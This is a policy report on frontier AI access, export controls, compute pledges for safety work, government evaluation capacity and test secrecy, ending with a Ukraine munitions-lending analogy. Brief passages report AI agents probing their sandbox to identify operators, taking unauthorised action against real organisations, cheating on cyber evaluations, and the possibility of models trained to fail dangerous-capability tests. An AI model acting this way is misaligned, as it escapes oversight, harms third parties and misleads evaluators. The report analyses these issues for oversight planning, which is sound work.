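American users regained access to Mythos 5 first. On 26 June the government approved access for US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, around 100 of them according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The end of the licence requirement did not automatically restore foreign partners' access to Mythos 5, the more powerful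 cyber model, and Anthropic was still working with the government on when to readmit those in Glasswing.

A shortage of compute did not cause the Fable 5 shutdown. Anthropic lost no chips on 12 June and kept serving its other models. Paying for priority protects a customer from other customers' demand but not from a US government decision, so a foreign company with reserved throughput and first place in the queue would have lost Fable 5 at the same time as everyone else.

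Andrew Bloster, of the software-security company Black Duck, said security leaders around the world had become wary of models that could be "pulled from the global market", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*.

### What allies can use

The July reports that the White House was deciding who got new models also covered the laboratories' partner lists. According to Constantin, CNBC reported that the administration would approve the lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak under a new scheme called Gold Eagle. Quartz (2026), summarising the same report, described a central body with authority to decide which partners could use new models.

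The government has also shared its framework for vetting the models only with a select group of companies, according to Forlini (2026) in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. An ally waiting for a new model therefore can't learn from public documents what checks the model must pass first.

The best evidence on allied access concerns Britain. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before releasing the model on 1 September. Anthropic reportedly gave similar American organisations access. The technology site tbreak reported that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at launch, while Anthropic worked with the government on admitting others.

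ITPro could not get Anthropic to explain the decision. A chip shortage is an unlikely reason, because a few testers need very little capacity. The median British run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so a hundred runs at that price would have cost about $17,000. British officials reportedly saw the decision as part of a protectionist shift among American technology companies.

Later in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US officials had checked them. The reason given was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). On 12 October the British government announced that the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was "very confident" that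 Britain could test the latest models. He was more cautious about how long this would last, saying that a country reliant on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

On 1 December the institute published its results from testing two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards disabled, which is deeper access than ordinary customers get. For Anthropic's newest restricted models, the public evidence of access is the minister's assurance.

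It is much less clear what other allied governments can use. Glasswing's partners came from more than 15 countries in June, but they may be banks or power companies rather than governments. Mythos 5.2, a later model, is available to vetted organisations, and security teams can apply for its advanced cyber abilities, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Standard access costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and a faster mode costs twice as much. No public evidence shows which allied governments, if any, have passed the vetting.

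An ally given access has to accept Anthropic's data terms. The 30-day retention rule covers Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, even when customers use the model through another company's cloud service. Anthropic promised to use the data only for safety purposes and to log every time an employee views it. Still, an allied agency that used the model to look for weaknesses in its own networks would leave a record of those weaknesses with a foreign company for a month.

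### Dividing compute inside the laboratory

Many of the chips that answer users' requests could instead train the next model, run safety experiments or serve outside evaluators. If a laboratory has a fixed number of chips, any it adds to serving users must come from other work. When Anthropic gave more subscribers access to Fable 5 in July, Willison speculated about whether it would have to scale back training.

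Safety research competes poorly for compute when there isn't enough to go around. A laboratory that takes chips from its products loses revenue, and one that takes them from a large training run may delay its next model, but no customer complains if it postpones a safety experiment. Safety work gets more resources when a release depends on it. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards. Research into the risks of models that don't exist yet has no launch date to make it as urgent.

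In July 2023, OpenAI tried to reserve compute for safety research. It created a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured to date, over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Outsiders couldn't confirm this without OpenAI's usage records.

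### What makes a compute pledge checkable

Even if the records had been public, the wording of OpenAI's pledge would have been a problem, because the amount of compute owed to the safety team did not grow with the laboratory's total. A laboratory that made the same promise when it had 10,000 GPUs would owe its safety team 2,000 of them. If it had 100,000 GPUs four years later, it could keep the promise while giving the team only 2% of them.

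The four-year period is also a problem because no one could prove after a year that the laboratory had broken its pledge. Two thousand GPUs provide about 70 million GPU-hours in four years (2,000 × 8,760 × 4). The laboratory could provide the same total by giving the team nothing for three years and 8,000 GPUs in the fourth.

A pledge to devote 20% of compute to safety should specify whether that means 20% of all compute or of research compute. If a laboratory uses 6,000 of its 10,000 GPUs for customers, 3,000 for training and 1,000 for research, the first is 2,000 GPUs and the second is 200. The pledge also has to define what counts as safety work. Fable 5's safeguards include smaller AI systems that check conversations for misuse, and these need chips too. A laboratory that counted them might meet its target without running any safety research experiments.

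The period for meeting the commitment should be short, with a minimum for each quarter, so that a laboratory can't leave it all until the end. Someone outside the laboratory's management also has to see which jobs ran on which chips and be free to publish what they find.

OpenAI recently signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the assessment, they can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The firms will not audit how OpenAI divides its chips, but evaluators with this much access could plausibly check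 a compute pledge too if OpenAI also gave them its records of chip use.

In June 2026, when the government lifted the export controls, Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* to provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. It gave no amount, start date or end date. Officials will know how much compute they receive, but they won't know what share of Anthropic's total that is unless the company tells them the total.

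The last row of the table shows an invented pledge that an outsider could check.

| Pledge | Denominator | Period | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: 20% for alignment research | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years | Nobody named in the pledge |
| Anthropic, June 2026: a "significant" allocation for government work | None | None | The government, for the amount it receives |
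| Invented: 10% for safety research, excluding filters on customers' requests | All GPU-hours the company uses | Every quarter | An outside auditor with records of chip use |

Even the hypothetical pledge doesn't give the safety team a place in the priority order. The laboratory could supply the full 10% on nights and weekends and take the chips back whenever customers were busy. The team would get its GPU-hours, but it couldn't run an experiment that needed 500 connected chips for an uninterrupted week.

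## Sharing evaluators, red teams and tests

A laboratory's safety researchers may have to wait for chips, but they already have access to the model. Outside evaluators have to request access and often get it only a few weeks before release.

### One evaluation, from request to report

Suppose a developer offers Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) a new model 30 days before launch. The two sides first agree on what the testers will see, such as the finished product or a version with its safeguards switched off. Standing agreements can settle some of this in advance. For example, the *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, from AISI's parent department DSIT, gives AISI priority technical access to the company's frontier models. Agreeing on access takes senior specialists' time but hardly any compute.

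AISI's engineers then prepare an isolated environment, though it is not always fully isolated. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and inferred who was operating it, despite countermeasures. Later that year, agents in a routine cyber test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and AISI changed its security arrangements.

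Testing can follow the three levels in AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024). Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. They use a lot of compute and many held-out tasks but few people. If the results are worrying or surprising, specialists spend another week or two devising new attacks, trying to get the model's best performance, and studying individual successes and failures. After a large jump in ability, AISI may bring in a full red team, or study whether people do a harmful task better with the model than with an internet search. That can take several more weeks.

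AISI called this scheme a work in progress, and it is hard to fit into 30 days. If the automated tests and the specialists' work take two weeks each, the red team starts two days before launch. AISI could start the red team earlier, but it would then commit its scarcest people before knowing whether the model needed them.

Someone also has to check how the model got its score. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* analysed 6,390 records of agents at work, many of them dozens of pages long. At ten minutes each, one person would need 1,065 hours to read them, or almost seven months of full-time work. AISI has since released software that helps with this work. AISI still has to do these checks because a high score may not reflect real skill. In July 2026, it reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

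AISI shares its findings with the developer and officials, and publishes some of them. It doesn't certify that a model is safe, and the developer decides whether to release it.

A partner that borrows only one of these resources may be no better off. Seconded testers can't start without access to the model, and running the tests without a secure environment would be a serious risk.

### What the institutes have

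AISI has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to its website in June 2026. Rosa Del Mar's *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model* (2026), an automated summary of an interview and so a weaker source, puts its total staff at about 200. AISI also has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, but that figure covers the whole programmes, so it can't be used to work out how many GPU-hours AISI could lend. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but it is unclear how many years the money has to cover.

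AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year, according to *Our First Year* by Ilott and Leung, its director and chief technology officer at the time. Longterm Wiki's summary of the institute's 2025 review puts the two-year total at more than 30 systems. If the two counts are comparable, AISI tested about as many models in its second year as in its first, although its technical team had grown from about two dozen people in early 2024. Deeper tests may have taken up much of the extra staff time, but AISI also does its own research and funds research by others.

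The institute's managers may also be stretched. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to its request for a meeting, and then offered a date when MPs were away. This is weak evidence about testing capacity, since poor administration could equally explain the delay.

The American institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to an AP report published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The government recently changed the institute's name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The administration also planned to move three of the institute's senior officials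 to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

Some people think being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more money. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). As with the spy agencies' chips, authorisation permits the spending but doesn't provide the money. CAISSI can also get help from its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In July, the institute launched a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026).

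Unlike the other two, the EU AI Office has legal powers under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models and to appoint outside experts to do so. In 2025 the European Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, but this included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, so fewer people could test a model. The office's evaluation budget, compute and number of completed tests were not researched for this report.

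### How AISI chooses models

In February 2024 AISI lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). It estimated the risk that models had harmful abilities from evidence such as training compute, and chose which to test based on that risk and how accessible the models would be. By October it was concentrating on systems likely to match or beat the best general-purpose models, though it recognised that this could miss other risky systems. A small model specialised in biology, for example, might be dangerous without being good at much else.

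AISI now describes its policy more broadly on its website, as testing "leading AI systems before they are released publicly", but gives no formal rule for which systems count as leading. Its published tests from 2026 cover the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models and the strongest open-weight (publicly downloadable) models, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. It has also studied the safeguards on open-weight protein models, so its work is no longer limited to general-purpose systems.

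AISI cannot freely choose which unreleased models to test, because developers provide them voluntarily. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 before its release, so AISI could not have tested it early even if it had been the top priority.

In 2024 the institute suggested testing a model again after a major update, when a developer adds a tool such as web search, or when outsiders find a new way to improve the model's performance. A model with four such changes could need five evaluations, including the first, so counting models can greatly understate the work.

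Outsiders know even less about how American officials choose, because the White House had not published its vetting framework as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### What the lender gives up

Test results are the easiest thing to share because copying a report takes almost no effort. But they often contain sensitive material, and readers could use a detailed account of a successful attack to repeat it. A government can't take back a report once it has shared it. If it reveals a developer's secrets to another government, that developer may be less willing to provide its next model.

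Software is safer to share. AISI released Inspect, its program for running evaluations, in April 2024, and by November other governments and some leading developers were using it. AISI has to spend time maintaining it but gives up little else, and other users may find and fix faults. In November it also released dozens of evaluations to run in Inspect. AISI gave up more by publishing those, because public tests can't be used as held-out tests, but they are still good for practice and for checking methods.

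A holder that lends staff loses their working time, plus the time they spend handing over their projects. If AISI lent five of its 100 technical staff for six months, it would lose 2.5% of its technical time for the year. The loss would be much worse if those five were its only specialists in, say, chemical weapons, because AISI could not test models in that field until they returned. They might bring back useful knowledge of the partner's methods.

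Lent compute, as explained earlier, costs the holder only the hours that it would have used itself.

### Keeping a test secret

Held-out tests are the riskiest thing to share. Scale AI, a data company, built a 600-question chemistry test called DualChem with CAISSI and has kept the data secret. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, explained that models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed tests, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. An overfitted model does well on the test's questions without being equally good at similar ones.

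Suppose a model can solve 40% of the small laboratory's 200 secret tasks. Its developer obtains 50 of them and trains the model until it solves all 50. The model now scores 55%, because it solves those 50 plus 40% of the other 150, or 110 out of 200. Testers who know which tasks leaked can drop them and get the correct score of 40%, but if they know only that some leaked, they can't trust the score.

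In tests of dangerous abilities, a score that is too low is worse than one that is too high. A developer that knows the questions could train its model to refuse or fail them, which would make the model look safer than it is. AISI said in 2024 that it kept its methods confidential to prevent manipulation.

Each partner that holds a copy of a test could leak it, and the lender may never find out. If each of ten partners has a 5% chance of leaking the test in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

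A lender can avoid handing over copies of a test by running it for the partner. The partner names a model and arranges access to it if necessary, and the lender runs the tasks and sends back a score. This may be the only way to share some tests. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A government may be unable to show that knowledge even to an ally.

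The partner has to trust a score that it can't check. The lender could show it ten sample tasks and then retire them, which would use up 5% of a 200-task test. The lender should also limit how much detail it returns, because a partner that gets per-task results for many models can gradually work out what the test contains.

Running the test this way protects it from the partner, but the model's developer may still keep a record of the questions. Scale had already run DualChem on about 30 frontier models when it announced the test, so other companies may have records of its questions. Testers can avoid this with an open-weight model by running it on their own machines. For other models, the developer must agree either not to keep the prompts or to let testers run the model somewhere the developer can't see the prompts.

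### Joint tests and promises of joint tests

AISI has signed several cooperation agreements, but only some have led to published joint tests.

| Agreement or group | Promise | Joint tests listed by AISI up to late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US–UK agreement, April 2024 | At least one joint test of a publicly accessible model; staff exchanges; shared information | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024; Kimi K3 in 2026 |
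| International network of institutes | Cooperation on the science of evaluation | Test of AI agents, July 2025 |
| UK–Australia agreement, May 2026 | Shared best practice and research findings | None |
| UK–Germany statement, June 2026 | Shared best practice; exchanges of knowledge and expertise | None |

The UK's agreement with the United States has produced the most. The announcement, which WKGC reposted as *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, promised a joint test of a publicly available model. The two institutes went further and tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Ilott and Leung reported "several joint testing exercises" by November 2024, so some probably remain unpublished. It is unclear how many staff the institutes have exchanged.

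The next joint evaluation on AISI's list with only its American counterpart was in July 2026. It found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was behind the leading closed American models in cyber ability. Kimi K3 is open-weight, so neither institute needed the other, or an American laboratory, to get access to it. Access to unreleased American models has been less certain since September, when the White House tried to put its own checks ahead of AISI's.

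The international network grew out of the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), in which ten countries and the European Union affirmed the importance of working together. The statement did not oblige anyone to run tests. By November 2024, the network included ten institutes.

In a joint testing exercise in July 2025, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. AISI and its partners tested open-weight and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. They focused more on learning how to test agents properly than on how well each model did. Earlier exercises had shown that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

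The members avoided exposing their secret tests to one another by using public benchmarks. Developers might already have trained on these benchmarks, but this mattered less than it would have if the exercise had been meant to rank models. The exercise was useful groundwork, because two institutes can't rely on each other's results if their methods give different answers for the same model. It did not show that the network could test an unreleased model quickly. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice.

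The newer agreements mostly concern sharing knowledge. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026) describes AISI sharing best practice through the network and bilateral partnerships. In the *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, published by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, the two governments also promise to align their research priorities, but they do not name a model to test, a number of staff to exchange or an amount of compute to share. Germany's minister pointed out that the EU AI Office has its own powers under the AI Act, so a bilateral agreement with Germany does not change them. The statement could still lead to joint tests, since four months was not long to arrange one.

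### How the queue grows

A partner's request costs more than the hours needed to carry it out, because it can delay everyone behind it. In an illustrative model, a single team does one evaluation at a time, in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random, and evaluations vary in length (following an exponential distribution) with an average of two weeks. If the team is busy for a fraction *u* of its time, its *utilisation*, then

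average wait in weeks = 2 × u / (1 − u)

| Utilisation | Evaluations a year | Average wait before testing starts | Finished within 30 days of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 | 2 weeks | 66% |
| 80% | 21 | 8 weeks | 35% |
| 90% | 23 | 18 weeks | 19% |
| 95% | 25 | 38 weeks | 10% |

If a team at 80% utilisation takes on four extra evaluations a year for an ally, its utilisation rises to about 95% and the average wait rises from 8 weeks to 38. The team needs the unused 20% of its time to cope when several requests arrive together.

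This model is deliberately simple, and its waits are often longer than real ones. If every evaluation took exactly two weeks, the waits would be half as long. AISI can also run several tests at once, and two teams sharing one queue would have average waits of 3.6 weeks at 80% and 18.5 weeks at 95%. These are long-run averages, and a queue would take many years to grow to 38 weeks. A sensible manager would turn requests away before then, or let urgent ones go first. But developers often release models at about the same time as their competitors, which makes the peaks worse.

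A safety test result is much less useful if it arrives after the model's release. The developer of a closed model can still strengthen its safeguards or withdraw it, but some people may already have misused it. If the model is open-weight, nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

A report can also arrive too late to warn of what other models will soon be able to do. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models had about the same cyber abilities as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing a closed model early therefore gives a government a few months to prepare for similar abilities in models that anyone can download. After 38 weeks in the queue and two weeks of testing, the report would arrive more than nine months after the request. By then, open-weight models would already have caught up if AISI's estimate still held.

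### Why each test is getting more expensive

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in summer 2026, tested models with different limits on the tokens they could use for each task. More tokens let an agent work for longer, correct its mistakes or make several attempts. About 8% of AISI's short cyber challenges took at least ten million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

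The token limit had a large effect on AISI's headline result, an estimate of the length of cyber task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a low limit hid some of the recent progress.

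More compute doesn't always improve results. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual compute limit. AISI thinks more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Cybersecurity and software engineering are the only fields in which it has tested the link between a task's length and the compute needed, and even there the results vary a lot.

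Still, an institute that wants to know what a model can do in a cyberattack has to pay for long runs. At the price of the GPT-6.2 Astra tests described earlier, about $2.30 per million tokens, an attempt costs about $6 if it uses 2.5 million tokens and $115 if it uses 50 million. Running 78 tasks ten times each would cost at most about $4,500 at the lower token limit and $90,000 at the higher one. Testing ten models a year at the higher limit would take up to 9% of CAISSI's $10 million budget for cyber tests alone. If the developer provided the tokens free, it would give up serving capacity that customers could otherwise have used.

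Long runs also take more time. At the speed of those tests, 50 million tokens take about ten and a half hours, compared with half an hour for 2.5 million. Testers can run many attempts in parallel, but they can't divide up a single long one. AISI mentions a model that used up to a billion tokens to rebuild an existing program from scratch. At the same speed, a billion-token attempt would take almost nine days.

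Small delays matter when a team is already busy. In the queue example, if a team at 80% utilisation keeps getting the same number of requests but the average evaluation takes 10% longer, or 2.2 weeks, utilisation rises to 88% and the average wait doubles to 16 weeks.

AISI is trying to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones and to find the smallest compute budget that gives a reliable answer. It has also released a tool, optstop, that stops testing once an estimate is precise or stable enough and uses the compute where the answer is still uncertain. These methods could save a lot of compute, but a prediction from small runs might miss a sudden improvement at high budgets, which testers most need to know about.

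Two institutes may reach very different conclusions about the same model if one allows it 2.5 million tokens and the other allows 50 million. A partner that receives a score therefore needs to know the compute budget used to produce it.

### More demand for the same specialists

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a laboratory. OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators could catch problems during training rather than in the last 30 days, and would spend less time arranging access for each new model.

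But someone who works full-time inside one company can't test another company's models. If Anthropic and OpenAI each took, say, ten evaluators, the two companies would need 20 specialists, equal in number to a fifth of AISI's technical staff. If some came from AISI, its queue would grow. In the earlier example, losing one tester in ten would raise the average wait from 8 weeks to about 18, if each evaluation took the remaining testers proportionately longer. The embedded evaluators might learn how to help AISI and its allies test faster, but only if the companies let them share what they learned.

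From 2028, Illinois will require audits too. These may not need all the same people, since an accountant or a lawyer can check whether a company followed its own safety procedures, but checking whether its safeguards work takes a red team. The 2028 date gives auditors time to recruit and train people, which would take too long if they started when the audits were due. Extra demand should eventually draw more people into the field. Until then, it will probably raise salaries, which laboratories can afford more easily than public institutes can.

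Hiring contractors may add less capacity than it seems to, because other clients may rely on the same people. By February 2024 AISI had partnered with 22 organisations, and two of them, METR and Apollo Research, had helped it prepare demonstrations for the first AI safety summit. Both also have agreements to assess OpenAI's safety work. If AISI, OpenAI and an allied government each count on the same ten people in an emergency, the three will have to share them.

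Clients that use the same contractor are exposed to the same mistakes. The security company Irregular worked with AISI on its earlier study of token limits, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Irregular was also involved in some of the 2026 incidents in which models under test attacked real organisations. When a contractor has to stop work and fix its systems, all its clients can lose testers at once. If the fault affected past results, two institutes that used the contractor may have agreed only because their results contained the same error.

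CAISSI's use of Scale also creates a risk that DualChem's questions could reach AI developers. Scale has long sold training data to developers, and Meta, which makes its own frontier models, bought 49% of the company in 2025. Nothing suggests that Scale has passed the questions to anyone, but the test's secrecy depends partly on how well it separates its government work from its work for developers.

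## How lending weakens readiness

A holder can lend capacity for years without harm and then fail at an urgent job that needs it, so a good record of past loans is weak evidence that lending is safe. The best-documented precedent is the large amount of ammunition the United States has sent Ukraine from its own stocks since 2022. Auditors, think tanks and reporters have followed the effects.

### Five routes from a loan to a shortfall

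The most obvious danger is that lent capacity is unavailable when its holder needs it. Supercomputer owners in the 2020 pandemic consortium diverted machines to virus research, and projects in other fields had to wait. This reported case comes from scientific computing in general rather than AI.

Recall can also take longer than the partner promised. With a 14-day recall, the hypothetical small laboratory with 200 GPUs on loan finishes its urgent safety test in 26 days. If the partner has put confidential data on the machines and its security staff take 30 days to clear them, the test takes 37 days.

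The lender and the partner may need the same capacity in the same crisis. Suppose five of an institute's testers are working for an ally when a criminal group publishes a model that can break into hospital networks. Both governments want to know within days what the model can do. The institute has the right to recall its testers, but doing so would leave the ally without help when it needs it most.

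Partners can come to treat repeated favours as permanent. British officials reportedly complained of protectionism over Mythos 5.1, which suggests that they had come to expect early access, though nothing indicates that giving it had reduced Anthropic's readiness. Repeatedly lending GPUs, however, could reduce a lab's readiness. If a laboratory has 300 spare GPUs, lends 30 more each quarter and renews every loan to avoid offending anyone, it will have none left to spare after two and a half years.

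Finally, specialists who help partners have less time for maintenance and new tests. Suppose an institute has 205 held-out tasks, uses up 20 a month and writes 20 replacements. When its writers start answering a partner's questions, their output falls to 10 a month. Evaluations continue as normal for about 20 months before the tasks run out. Since extra tasks take nine months to write and check, the institute has to notice the problem in the first 11 months, while it still has plenty of tasks.

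### Weapons sent to Ukraine

US presidents can send another country weapons straight from military stocks under *presidential drawdown authority*. The usual limit is $100 million a year, but Congress raised it by billions. GAO, Congress's audit office, reports in *Presidential Drawdown Authority* (2025) that the president authorised $31.7 billion of drawdowns for Ukraine between October 2021 and January 2025.

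In the first year of the war, the think tank CSIS estimated how long it would take to replace some of these weapons. The method in CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Inventories* amounts to

time to rebuild = wait for the first delivery + quantity sent / (production rate − own routine use)

| Munition | Sent to Ukraine | Production at the time | Time to rebuild at that rate | Time to rebuild at a higher, surge rate |
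|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javelin anti-tank missile | 8,500 | About 1,000 a year | 12.5 years | 6.5 years |
| Excalibur guided artillery shell | Up to 5,200 | About 1,000 a year | 7 years | 4 years |
| Ordinary 155 mm artillery shell | About 1,000,000 | 3,250 a month | Probably never | About 6 years |

Simple division gives 8.5 years for the Javelin. The estimate is longer because the first missile typically arrives about two years after the contract, and American troops use some of the output in training. Washington had stopped sending Javelins by then because the remaining stock was too small for other war plans, such as those for Korea or the Baltic countries.

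A lender cannot rebuild its stock while its own routine use takes everything the factories make. American training needed about as many ordinary shells as the country produced, so the Army's stock could not recover until production rose.

The production figure for shells is uncertain. *The Precarious State of US Defense Stockpiles* (2022), from the defence industry association NDIA, gives a capacity of 14,400 a month in September 2022, more than four times the CSIS figure. CSIS based its rates on what past budgets had funded, which may explain some of the gap. Even the higher number is about a seventh of the 100,000 shells the United States gave Ukraine the following month.

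CSIS warned of a possible crisis over artillery ammunition, but the Pentagon's inspector general was more reassuring 18 months later. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the DoD's Replenishment and Management of 155mm High Explosive Ammunition* (2024) found that the Army and Marine Corps had an effective strategy for their remaining shells. The Army saved its newer shells by training with an older type where it could, and it invested in factories. The finding was about how well the services managed their shells, and doesn't show that they had enough.

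### How the Pentagon judges the effect on itself

Before a drawdown, the armed services must assess what they have available and how sending it would affect their readiness and budgets, under DSCA's *Sections 506 and 552 of the Foreign Assistance Act*, part of the manual of the agency that manages drawdowns. The agency passes these assessments to the Joint Staff, which can take a disputed item to the defence secretary or the deputy secretary. The Pentagon has also told the services to assess the combined effect of all previous drawdowns and use that as the baseline for the next one. This is sensible because small drawdowns that each look harmless can together weaken readiness.

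GAO's *Security Assistance* (2016) examined drawdowns from 2011 to 2015 and found that the Army and the Air Force, which delivered about 96% of the aid by value, had not done the required assessments or made anyone responsible for them. The services now write readiness statements, but GAO found no budget assessments for any of the 21 more recent packages it reviewed. The Pentagon plans to update its guidance on roles and risks by January 2027, almost five years after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

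Replacing the aid has also cost more than its recorded value. GAO says the Pentagon received $45.8 billion to replace what it sent Ukraine, and officials expected to need more. DoD OIG's *Audit of Controls Over Funds Provided for the Replenishment of Defense Articles* (2025) puts the replacement money at $39.3 billion, for aid worth $31.8 billion. By either figure, a lender that had budgeted only for the recorded value would have run short of money.

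### The pause of July 2025

On 1 July 2025, Politico and other outlets reported that the United States had paused some deliveries to Ukraine, including *interceptors*, the missiles that shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the next day that the department was reviewing its capabilities to make sure military aid "aligns with our defense priorities" (Lopez, 2025, *DOD 'Capability Review' to Analyze Where Military Aid Goes*). He would not say which weapons were on hold or since when (Defense One, 2025, *Pentagon confirms it's holding up weapons promised to Ukraine*).

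Officials gave conflicting accounts of the pause. A White House spokesperson said it followed a completed review, while Parnell said the review was still under way (Air Force Times, *Ukraine arms freeze part of wider military aid review, Pentagon says*, 2025). Another White House official later said there had never been a pause. Different press reports named the Pentagon's policy chief, the deputy secretary and the defence secretary as the person behind it. When a reporter asked President Trump who had ordered it, he said he didn't know.

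They also disputed whether stocks were low. The Guardian reported that the United States had only about 25% of the Patriot interceptors it needed. It cited a Pentagon tracker that calculates the minimum stock of each munition that the military's war plans require, and said several munitions had been below that minimum for years. A Pentagon spokesman answered that "readiness isn't in question". The War Zone's *Patriot Missile Stockpile Concerns Grow, Pentagon Claims It Has Enough* reported both claims but could not verify the Guardian's. Mark Cancian, a CSIS analyst, told the military news site The War Horse that outsiders have to infer the size of the stockpile because the Pentagon doesn't publish it.

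Part of the explanation may be a change in the target. In April 2025 the Army raised the number of advanced Patriot interceptors it planned to acquire from 3,376 to 13,773. The old target is 24.5% of the new one, so an army that had just met its goal in March would have had about a quarter of its new goal in May, even if it had fired or given away no missiles. The match with the Guardian's 25% could be a coincidence, since the newspaper described a tracker based on war plans. Still, a percentage of an undisclosed requirement can't show how much of a shortage comes from lending.

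Trump announced on 7 July that deliveries would continue, and said the next day that Russia was killing too many people. Copp (2025) reported in *Trump administration is sending weapons to Ukraine again after Pentagon pause* that artillery shells and guided rockets were moving again by 9 July, but it was unclear whether Patriots would follow. Axios reported that Trump had promised ten interceptors, fewer than in the paused shipment.

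No factory could have refilled the stockpile in a week, so the resumption reflects either a decision to accept more risk or a view that the risk had never been serious. The Pentagon had not named any task it could not do or a stock level at which it would resume deliveries, so Ukraine could not predict how long the pause would last or challenge the reason for it.

### Interceptor stocks in 2026

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, then used up interceptors much faster than aid to Ukraine had. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* estimates that American forces fired about half of their Patriots. By late July the stock had fallen by about 65%, according to a think-tank estimate in ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026). In August, PBS News' *U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe 'beyond critical'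 due to Iran war* (2026) reported that a US defence official and a NATO official were worried about how vulnerable this left NATO countries to a Russian attack.

Ukraine has received about 600 Patriots since 2022, but some came from Europe or straight from the factory and so did not reduce American stocks. CSIS found that the United States has sent Ukraine 102 kinds of item and used only four of those kinds in the air war against Iran. It concludes that aid is generally not a problem, except for a few scarce munitions such as the Patriot and the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. Most American Stingers went to Ukraine. The shortage of Patriots predates the aid. David Shank, a former commandant of the Army's air defence school, told The War Zone that "we were short in 2021".

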